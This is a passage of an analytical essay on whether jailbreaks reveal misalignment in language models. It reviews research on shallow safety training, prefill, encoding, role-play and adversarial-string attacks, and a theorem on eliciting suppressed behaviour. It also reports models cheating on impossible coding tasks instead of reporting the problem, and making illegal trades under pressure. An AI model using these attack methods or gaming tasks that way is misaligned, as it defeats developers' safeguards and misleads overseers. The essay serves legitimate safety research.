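Pope's argument works on the first definition, but that definition is a poor guide to safety. A model that perfectly served each user would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directed it. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they list robustness among the remedies. On their account, successful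 alignment worsens a danger that jailbreak resistance reduces, which is a good reason to treat them as separate problems.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, also distinguishes misuse from misalignment, but says that its categories overlap. It counts harm that a user intends as misuse, and discusses jailbreak resistance under that heading. It defines misalignment as the system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system did not know it would cause. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned. If an attacker tricks a model into thinking a request is harmless, the result is misuse combined with a mistake. If the model recognises the harm and helps anyway, the result is both misuse and misalignment. Classifying jailbreaks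 as misuse therefore doesn't settle whether they are also evidence of misalignment.

Other researchers call jailbreaks alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment research blog, includes compliance with a jailbreak among ten such failures, alongside deception and power seeking. The list also includes hallucination, in which a model makes claims that its source does not support, so "alignment failure" here seems to mean almost any behaviour that safety training should prevent.

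Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, propose separating two goals that developers currently pursue in the same training. They use "alignment" for following human intentions and values, which depend on context, and "capability control" for hard limits that should hold in every context, including under attack. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for instance, would be off limits regardless of who asked or why. They suspect that the hard limits cause most of the loss of usefulness that people blame on alignment, such as refusals of harmless requests.

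In Siddiqui and colleagues' terms, a jailbreak that extracts the pathogen guidance is a failure of capability control, whatever else it is. But this label doesn't change the evidence. The developer wanted the model to follow a rule, trained it to do so, and got a model that follows the rule on most inputs but not all. Two people could accept the label and still disagree about whether this failure makes it more likely that training will also fail to instil other rules.

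It isn't always clear what the developer wanted, either. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. People who defend software also look for vulnerabilities, so whether an output like this breaks a rule depends on where the developer meant to draw the line.

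### Accidental harm and determined attackers

A developer might also reasonably not require a model to behave well on every input. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, argue that critics judge safety training by a task it was never suited to. They wrote the essay when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. They use "model alignment" to mean methods that change the model itself, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which excludes filters.

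They say this training largely solved a serious problem for ordinary users. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could produce bigoted text when a prompt merely mentioned Muslims. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a model called Galactica and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT users could still get offensive text, but only if they tried to.

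Narayanan and colleagues consider model alignment pointless against an adversary who can write code or has a small budget. Such a person can pay someone to train the refusals out of an open-weight model, and a government can train its own model. Removing refusals has since become easier. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) quotes Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, as saying that this was very complicated a year earlier but now "you can just do it from your phone". Narayanan and colleagues see a role for refusals against casual adversaries, such as a teenager who wants help bullying someone, but only as one defence among several.

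This is a good argument that a jailbreak may give a determined attacker little they could not get another way, but a weaker one that jailbreaks reveal nothing about training. Someone who retrains an open-weight model has changed it, so its later behaviour is poor evidence of what the developer achieved, whereas a jailbreak leaves the weights as the developer made them. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers study attacks both to defend against real attackers and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. For example, an engineer might want to know how a self-driving car could be made to crash even if nobody would ever try it. Narayanan and colleagues mostly address defence against real attackers.

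Their essay isn't optimistic about alignment either. They advise against relying on model alignment for catastrophic risks unless there are fundamental breakthroughs, and they expect alignment to matter more as AI systems gain autonomy. In a footnote, though, they dismiss as moot the question of whether alignment would protect people from a rogue AI. They argue that well before any AI goes rogue, society will have to prepare for malicious people using AI, and alignment won't stop those people. That doesn't follow. A town that has to prepare for arson will still have fewer fires if its wiring is safe.

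### Deceiving a well-meaning agent

A pharmacist who fills a skilfully forged prescription has good intentions and a false belief. Christiano's definition of alignment allows for such mistakes, since a system can try to do what someone wants and get it wrong. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, applies this idea to jailbreaks, arguing that they confuse a model about how to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm but "don't turn it evil".

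Some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo, an AI safety organisation, in which a model acted as a stock trader. Its colleagues put it under pressure and gave it inside information, and it sometimes made an illegal trade. The rate rose to nearly 100% when its instructions strongly encouraged such behaviour and fell to nearly 0% when they strongly discouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model had been trying to work out what its managers wanted. But clear instructions evidently aren't always enough. One reader of the post cited Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.5, which reports that the model cheated 35% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, even though the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

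Current models do seem easy to fool. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* calls them "suckers" that fall for stories very few humans would believe, and expects a superintelligence to be harder to trick. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI reviewers as "surprisingly gullible" about exaggerated reports from other AI systems.

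How easily someone is tricked also affects how we judge their honesty. Few people would doubt the honesty of a bank clerk whom a gang had spent months deceiving, but they might doubt a clerk who handed over the keys after one implausible story. By this standard, AISI's measurements of jailbreaking effort are some evidence about a model's values as well as its robustness. The increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours favours the separate-problem reading, at least for biological misuse in the two systems AISI compared.

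Deception explains some jailbreaks much better than others. An attacker who falsely claims to be a doctor gives the model a reason that, if true, would change what a well-meaning person should do, but an attacker who puts the request into code makes no false claim about who is asking or why. Other attacks move the model into a different persona, sometimes gradually over a long conversation. The commenter who called models suckers puts these in a separate class. In these cases the assistant's usual values no longer govern the output, so it is hard to say that the assistant was deceived.

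The argument's strength also depends on the kind of rule. The right answer to a question about medicine doses may depend on whether the user is a nurse, which a model usually can't check, so a false story can lead even a model with ideal values to give the wrong answer. But Siddiqui and colleagues want a rule with no exceptions against helping to make pathogens more lethal, and no story about the user's job or purpose could make it right to break such a rule. The attacker would have to hide what the request is for, or what the answer contains, well enough that the model didn't recognise it as dangerous. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* rejects the explanation that jailbreaks are purely a robustness problem, because models seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

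Research by FAR.AI found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Garriga-Alonso, who cites the research, had expected more capable models to resist jailbreaks better even without special training, as one might if jailbreaks were only a matter of gullibility. Larger models did learn from fewer examples during adversarial training, but attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did. Garriga-Alonso calls the results "basically a wash", though FAR.AI's researchers thought that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

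### Searching for failures that mean little

A real jailbreak can wrongly suggest that a model has bad intentions. *Automation collapse*, a post connected with AISI's safety-cases team, raises this problem in a discussion of using AI systems to automate alignment research. One way to check a model is to build a honeypot, a situation in which it could misbehave, and see whether it does. If the model is mostly aligned but vulnerable to jailbreaks, an AI system looking for evidence of misalignment could produce a "fake honeypot", a situation that looks natural but would almost never occur in practice. It might do this by searching through rewordings of a harmless prompt until one made the model misbehave.

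A reader asked why a natural-sounding rewording should count as unrealistic. The reply was that such an input is a real jailbreak, but may not be much evidence of "intentional misalignment by a model". Only someone willing to reject every model that can be jailbroken can treat the result as decisive, because a vulnerable model with good intentions would also fail the test.

Suppose a model with good aims misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 rewordings, and a model with bad aims misbehaves on 1 in 20. If a tester tries 10,000 rewordings at random, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives a more than 99.99% chance of at least one failure for either model, so a failure is almost no evidence of which model is being tested. With only 100 rewordings, the chance is about 9.5% for the model with good aims and 99.4% for the one with bad aims, so a failure is about ten times as likely if the aims are bad.

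An adaptive attack resembles the large search but is usually more efficient. Its success shows that some inputs produce bad outputs, which may be true of models with good aims as well as bad ones. At least in this example, the model's rate of misbehavior on inputs that weren't chosen to cause it is better evidence about its aims.

But the example assumes that a model with bad aims misbehaves fairly often. Such a model might misbehave only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage, which a random sample would probably miss but a search might find. Telling bad aims from poor robustness requires looking at what the failing inputs have in common. If they are unrelated odd wordings, poor robustness is a natural explanation. Bad aims become more plausible if the inputs are all situations in which the model could gain something or avoid detection.

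### The precedent of image classifiers

Machine learning systems were failing on inputs chosen to fool them long before chat assistants existed. By 2004 researchers were discussing how to get past spam filters that learn. In 2013 they found that small changes to a picture could fool an image classifier, and they have since found similar weaknesses in programs that answer questions about a text. In the standard version of the image problem, an attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even such "toy" problems remain largely unsolved after a decade, and that researchers don't fully understand why the weakness exists.

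This history is probably the best support for treating jailbreaks as a separate problem. An image classifier has no aims and no user to please, and nobody trained it with human ratings of its answers. If it shares a weakness with chat assistants, the cause is more likely something else they have in common, such as the way neural networks learn from examples. One would then expect jailbreaks whether or not safety training had given a model good aims, so finding them is only weak evidence about its aims.

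Carlini and colleagues showed a direct connection between fooling classifiers and jailbreaking language models. They tried existing automated text attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model with some safety training. The better attack made it produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% for the older GPT-2, which had no such training. But the same kinds of attack also failed in cases where the researchers had made sure that a successful input existed, so the low rate mainly reflected weak attacks rather than robustness. The team then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, and easily made them produce harmful text by slightly altering a picture, much as one would to fool a classifier.

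Many jailbreaks, however, are very unlike altered pixels. A jailbreak may be a story or a long argument that depends on its meaning. Programs beat people at attacking image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues note that people still find worse failures in language models than programs do. A weakness to persuasion or role-play might have a different cause from a weakness to tiny pixel changes. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence about attacks that use meaningless strings or altered images than about attacks that a person could read and follow.

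It is also unclear whether jailbreaks are harder or easier to prevent than other adversarial attacks. According to Zvi's *AI #27*, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, expected attacks through images to be much harder to stop than attacks through text, because pixel values can vary continuously. Rando and colleagues mention the view that preventing jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than making a classifier robust, because a developer only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier has to give each label in the right context. They are more pessimistic themselves, because researchers can't define harmful text as precisely as a wrong label, and an attacker on a chat assistant can write almost anything. In a talk that Willison (2024) quotes, Nicholas Carlini said that the field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years with very limited progress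 on images, and told alignment researchers: "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time."

Carlini's comparison is bad news for alignment if aligned systems have to behave well on every input. A general problem can still be an alignment problem, just as a bridge built from steel that cracks is unsafe even if its design is not to blame. Carlini and colleagues note that if a sufficiently advanced model had to be aligned to avoid an existential risk, an attack that made it misaligned even once could be devastating. They considered the alignment techniques of the time unlikely to remove such risks, because those techniques did not specifically account for inputs optimised to cause failure.

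The precedent could even support the shallow-patch reading. Suppose an image classifier fails because it learned a pattern that happened to separate the buses in its training pictures from everything else, rather than learning what a bus is. Its developers intended one rule and got another that agreed with it on ordinary images. The classifier would have no bad aims, but its training would have failed in the way the shallow-patch reading says safety training fails. Whether image classifiers are a reassuring precedent therefore depends on why they are so easy to fool, which researchers still don't fully understand.

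## The evidence that safety training changes models only shallowly

Research on why jailbreaks work often describes safety training as "shallow", but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that the training mainly affects the first words of an answer, that it changes the weights so slightly that a little further training undoes it, or that it works on inputs like those in training but fails on others. A model could have any one of these properties without the other two, and they don't bear equally on alignment difficulty.

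### Narrow generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later researchers still use this early explanation.

Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these into conflict. Suppose a model has learned to add a warning to every answer about medicines, and a user asks it to say in one word whether ibuprofen is a painkiller. The model can't both follow that instruction and add the warning.

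Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training covers far more material than safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training never touched. For example, if a developer used only English examples to train a model not to reveal the endings of detective novels, the model might still reveal them in Welsh.

Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' safety tests. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. They call this combination an adaptive attack, though the attacker only picks whichever attack works from a fixed list.

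Claude v1.3 withstood all the role-play attacks, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless control request put in the same role-play formats. It had apparently learned to refuse the format rather than judge the request, and other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode requests written in a certain encoding, while GPT-4 could and sometimes complied, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Such disguises now almost never work on the best-defended models, but developers also invested in safety training and filters, so this doesn't refute an argument about size alone.

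The same explanation may apply to combined attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked inside five models for a common cause of jailbreak success. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's internal state whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack types included in their training data, and more than 80% accurate for three of the models. On a type left out of that data, they were often less accurate than guessing. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit different features, which would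 explain why training a model against one attack gives limited protection against another. The evidence is indirect, since a probe can fail to generalise to a new attack type even where the model's own refusals would generalise.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training should be expected to generalise narrowly when developers add it to a finished system. The paper compares this with internet routing, whose designers did not plan for malicious network operators and which engineers have struggled to secure since. The comparison is a reason to expect narrow generalisation, but it can't show how narrow it is in a given model.

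### The first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow if it changes the model's choice of token mainly at the very start of the answer. To test for this, they compared safety-trained models with their base models.

At position k in an answer, let P(v) be the probability that the trained model gives to token v as the next one, and let Q(v) be the base model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

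D(k) = Σ P(v) · ln [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 75% and 25% for one model and the reverse for the other, it is about 0.55.

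Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They then ran these answers through the trained and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions diverged at each position. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

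Conversely, base models give far fewer harmful answers when their answers begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn in pre-training that a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin with one.

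This is enough in normal use because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays close to 1. The model is then safe unless something gets it past that first token, which is how several types of attack work.

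*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence is about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 by the later positions measured, which go up to the nineteenth token. These values are close to those in the two-token examples, so the later difference is smaller but not negligible.

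The pattern isn't specific to safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the differences between base and chat models also fade over the course of ordinary answers. The measurement requires the base model's probabilities, so nobody outside the companies can make it on models such as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures come from fairly small open-weight models.

### Why training concentrates there

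Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training data don't train a model to do anything deeper. People who write sample answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rated on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow a harmful opening.

Bach and colleagues look instead at the gradient, the signal the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. They argue that early tokens produce a stronger signal because the chain of computation leading to them is shorter and because they are part of the context for every token that follows. Later tokens affect less of the answer, and their signal gets diluted.

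Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue instead that models have little left to learn after the opening. Training pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model that has seen the first words of a refusal can already predict much of the rest, so training changes little there. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that become almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models they measured, p rose after the first positions but only to around 0.5, so the proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

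### What deeper training changes

If the opening of an answer is the weak point, a developer can train the model to recover from a harmful one. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began harmfully and then switched to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. After this training, the model diverged more from the base model at later token positions, and all three types of attack they tested became less successful.

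| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Automated search for a disruptive string | 37–66% | 18–19% |
| Varying how randomly the model picks tokens | 55–84% | 1–11% |

The small number of examples needed fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation better than Bach and colleagues'. If late positions received a weak signal simply because they are late, as Bach and colleagues propose, it should be hard to teach a model to switch to refusal dozens of tokens into an answer. Lyu and colleagues instead attribute the weak signal to how predictable the rest of an ordinary refusal is, so an unexpected switch would give the model plenty to learn from.

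The method slightly reduced the model's helpfulness in a standard test, in which a judge compares its answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A test like this would barely detect whether the model had become too cautious about borderline requests. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, O'Regan (2025) reports that two of the researchers were guarded about the method. Peter Henderson described the trade-off between safety and usefulness as a careful balancing act, and Prateek Mittal considered deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

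Other methods also increase depth, with uneven results. Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the trained model did. The success rate of prefill attacks, which supply the start of the answer, fell from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen 3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on general ability tests changed by little more than a point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. These methods are not yet universal, since *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that even the latest open-weight models were still vulnerable to prefill attacks and that larger size alone did not help.

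Safety training can have a shallow effect on a model's output even when the model still recognises harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers went on. The model evidently had information about the harm that it wasn't using to stop. This makes the weakness look more fixable, because a developer would need only to connect that recognition to the model's behaviour. It also makes it harder to explain such failures by saying that the model doesn't recognise what it is writing.

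### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to correct a bad start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open-weight reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple probe of the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether it would refuse. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time.

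The later part of a model's reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues kept the first fifth of a chain of reasoning and generated eight answers from it. The disagreement among the answers was below 0.2, on a scale where coin flips would score 0.875. The text sometimes appeared to shift from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards helping, but 71–92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the answer. Turning reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

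Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be sound, because some requests are easy to judge. The signal also appears only near the end of the prompt, so the decision can take the whole request into account. But the decisions were often wrong. On a set of difficult harmful requests, the models complied between 26.5% and 86.9% of the time. Training meant to improve their deliberation mostly made them refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. With one method, Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

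These findings also affect how to read more optimistic results. After Bach and colleagues trained Qwen 3, the number of its safe answers that included reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that keeps divergence from the base model high on safety data, throughout the reasoning and the answer, and low on general data. Both results show that the models write different text when a request is harmful, but not that the reasoning produces the decision.

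More reasoning may even make a model less robust. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), the same change to the input lowered a model's score by 6.67 percentage points without reasoning, 9.16 with a moderate amount and 12.51 with twice that amount. Ri and colleagues found a weakness at the beginning of the reasoning, but *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found one at the end. In several partly aligned models, the internal signal for refusal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safety behaviour in reasoning models can therefore also depend on a few positions, which need not be at the beginning.

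### What a theorem about suppressed behaviour proves

If safety training makes a harmful behaviour rare without removing it, perhaps some prompt can always bring it back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result of this kind. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

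Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence of text from the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by at least about e^β.

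The proof then works much like ordinary updating on evidence. If the prompt is text that the bad component would be far more likely to produce, the model's predictions shift towards that component. For any small number ε, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. A sufficient length for this prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4).

Since the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a length of about one to seven sentences. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used specially trained models as stand-ins.

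The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as applying to any behaviour the model has some probability of showing, with a chance of triggering it that grows with the length of the prompt. The theorem doesn't prove that an attacker can make any such behaviour almost certain. If γ is −0.2, for example, the model could still produce a very bad sentence 60% of the time and a very good one 40% of the time. The theorem guarantees near certainty only if γ is close to −1, which means that the bad component itself behaves badly almost every time.

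The theorem also requires more than a nonzero probability, which language models typically give to almost any sentence. It requires a bad component that stays bad under every prompt and remains distinct from the rest of the model, and a behaviour that turns up occasionally in unrelated contexts might not form one. The result also covers only the next sentence, and a model that produces one hostile sentence may be far from giving correct instructions for a difficult task. The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find in practice or whether it would get past a filter.

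Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may be partly self-defeating. Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the trained model than for its base version, which suggests that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. If training raised both ln 1/α and β fivefold, the main part of the required length, (ln 1/α)/β, would not change.

### Whether a shallow change can be reliable

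A safety decision can come early and still be reliable if the model judges the request correctly and nothing bypasses the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to achieve this by training the model to assess the request, then commit to a decision, and only then reply. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the decision controls much of what follows. A wrong decision can therefore lead to a wrong reply, although the training also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant.

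Even in a small model, early concentration is only part of the explanation for jailbreaks. The automated string search still succeeded 18–19% of the time after Qi and colleagues' deeper training. If early concentration explained most jailbreaks, that would be fairly good news about alignment difficulty, because it has an identifiable cause and small amounts of additional training greatly reduce it.

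The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to reliability. A programmer can make a bank's software check every payment by changing one line, while a large change to a model might only make it memorise a long list of bad requests. Whether the change lasts matters more. Qi and colleagues mention durability under later training as another kind of depth, and the evidence on durability is discouraging. Bach and colleagues found that customising three models on harmless material raised their rate of harmful answers from at most 1.4% to between 21% and 26%. Their repair method brought the rate back to 1% or less, but the developer has to notice the damage first. If other trained behaviours are equally fragile, a company could weaken them by accident while teaching a model something unrelated.

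Narrow generalisation bears most directly on alignment difficulty, because developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet. Refusal behaviour that lasts for a whole answer and survives later training is of little use if it doesn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of request. The evidence is mixed. FAR.AI's newly written versions of known jailbreaks often worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety training may have generalised well beyond its examples in those two models, or the filters around them may account for much of their resistance.

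## The argument that jailbroken models learned the wrong rule

If a model refuses familiar harmful requests but answers unfamiliar ones, it must have learned something that only partly overlaps with the developer's rule. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, the LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that this makes jailbreaks an alignment failure, and one of a kind that researchers had described before ChatGPT existed. The post opposes a view it calls alignment by default: human values are so common in training text that capable models pick them up naturally, so alignment should be fairly easy and get easier as models grow. The argument runs as follows:

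1. The rule against helping people cause serious harm should be easy to teach, because it is simple, common in human writing and heavily reinforced, and developers have strong reasons to make it hold.
2. Models recognise that a request is harmful, yet comply when someone changes its wording, language or format.
3. So models have learned narrow stand-ins for the rule, which lead to refusals on requests like those in training but not on others.
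4. If alignment doesn't come by default for such an easy rule, it shouldn't be expected for harder ones.

A model might learn a stand-in for the real rule, such as refusing any request that names a weapon in plain English. During training, it could score as well as a model that had learned the real rule. The two would differ when someone makes the same request in another language or inside a data file. A person who understood the rule would see that the answer is just as dangerous, so a model that now complies can't have been basing its refusals on the danger alone. The post covers only flagrant requests, such as those for instructions for a nerve agent, to avoid disputes about where the rule applies.

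### Inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) set out the inner alignment problem. Training searches for weights that do well on the developer's objective, and it might find a system that is itself an optimiser, searching for actions that serve its own objective. The problem is that this objective may differ from the developer's, even though the system did well in training.

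Researchers now often use the term more broadly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between what designers want, what they train for and what the system's behaviour reveals. A mismatch between the first two is outer misalignment, and a mismatch between the last two is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization. A model's goal misgeneralizes if, despite correct feedback in training, the model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

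*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that earned a reward only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, because the two usually coincided in training. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its own losses.

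When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this kind of incompetent behavior "capability misgeneralization." Greater capability would tend to fix this problem, but it can make an agent with the wrong goal more harmful.

Jailbroken models meet the competence requirement. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on ability tests, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Unlike the agent with the inverted view, the most capable models remain competent when a jailbreak works.

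Shah and colleagues also require that one can attribute a goal to the system in the new situation. For a jailbroken assistant, the goal might be to give an informative answer unless the request resembles those it learned to refuse. This goal fits the behaviour, but so would many others, because their definition requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as serving the goal. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or want anything.

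The post's conclusion is easier to establish, and less alarming, than the phrase "inner misalignment" may suggest. A model that learned a stand-in for the rule is inner misaligned in the broad sense, but the original sense also requires it to be an optimiser with its own objective, and answering a disguised question is hardly evidence of that. Jailbreaks do support the claim that training can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, which is one step in the argument that AI could become an existential risk. But they don't show that the resulting system is pursuing a hidden aim.

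### Whether training rewarded the intended rule

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct, and developers haven't always given correct feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspected that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had simply learned to be informative. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model had learned what they taught it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had scored such answers inconsistently, and Shah and colleagues left open whether this was goal misgeneralization.

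Raters today are much less likely to reward instructions for a nerve agent. But developers still train models to be helpful, and a model that gives this aim too much weight may fail even if it has learned the rule against harm. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, show how easily the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm can shift. They studied open-weight models that developers had trained further on mathematics, code or similar tasks, in one case on only 1,000 problems. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95% of them, without any jailbreak.

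Yong and Bach found that further training of one of these models had strongly raised an internal measure of its tendency to comply. When they repeated that training with as few as 50 safety examples mixed in, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had lost the rule, because 50 examples seem too few to teach it from scratch.

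A poor balance between aims is a good explanation when the developer wants the model to weigh benefits against harms, as with many questions about medicine or computer security. But when someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the developer wants the model to refuse without weighing the benefits. A model that would help if given a good enough reason has learned a different rule from the one intended, so a modified form of the post's conclusion still holds.

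The two explanations predict different failures. A model that learned narrow stand-ins for the intended rule should fail when a request looks unfamiliar, while a model that overvalues helpfulness should fail when there seems to be a good reason to help. Wei and colleagues found both kinds of failure in 2023. In Franco's more recent tests, one-shot persuasion succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than fixed disguises did. This fits the second explanation better, although the attacker also tailored the persuasion to each request.

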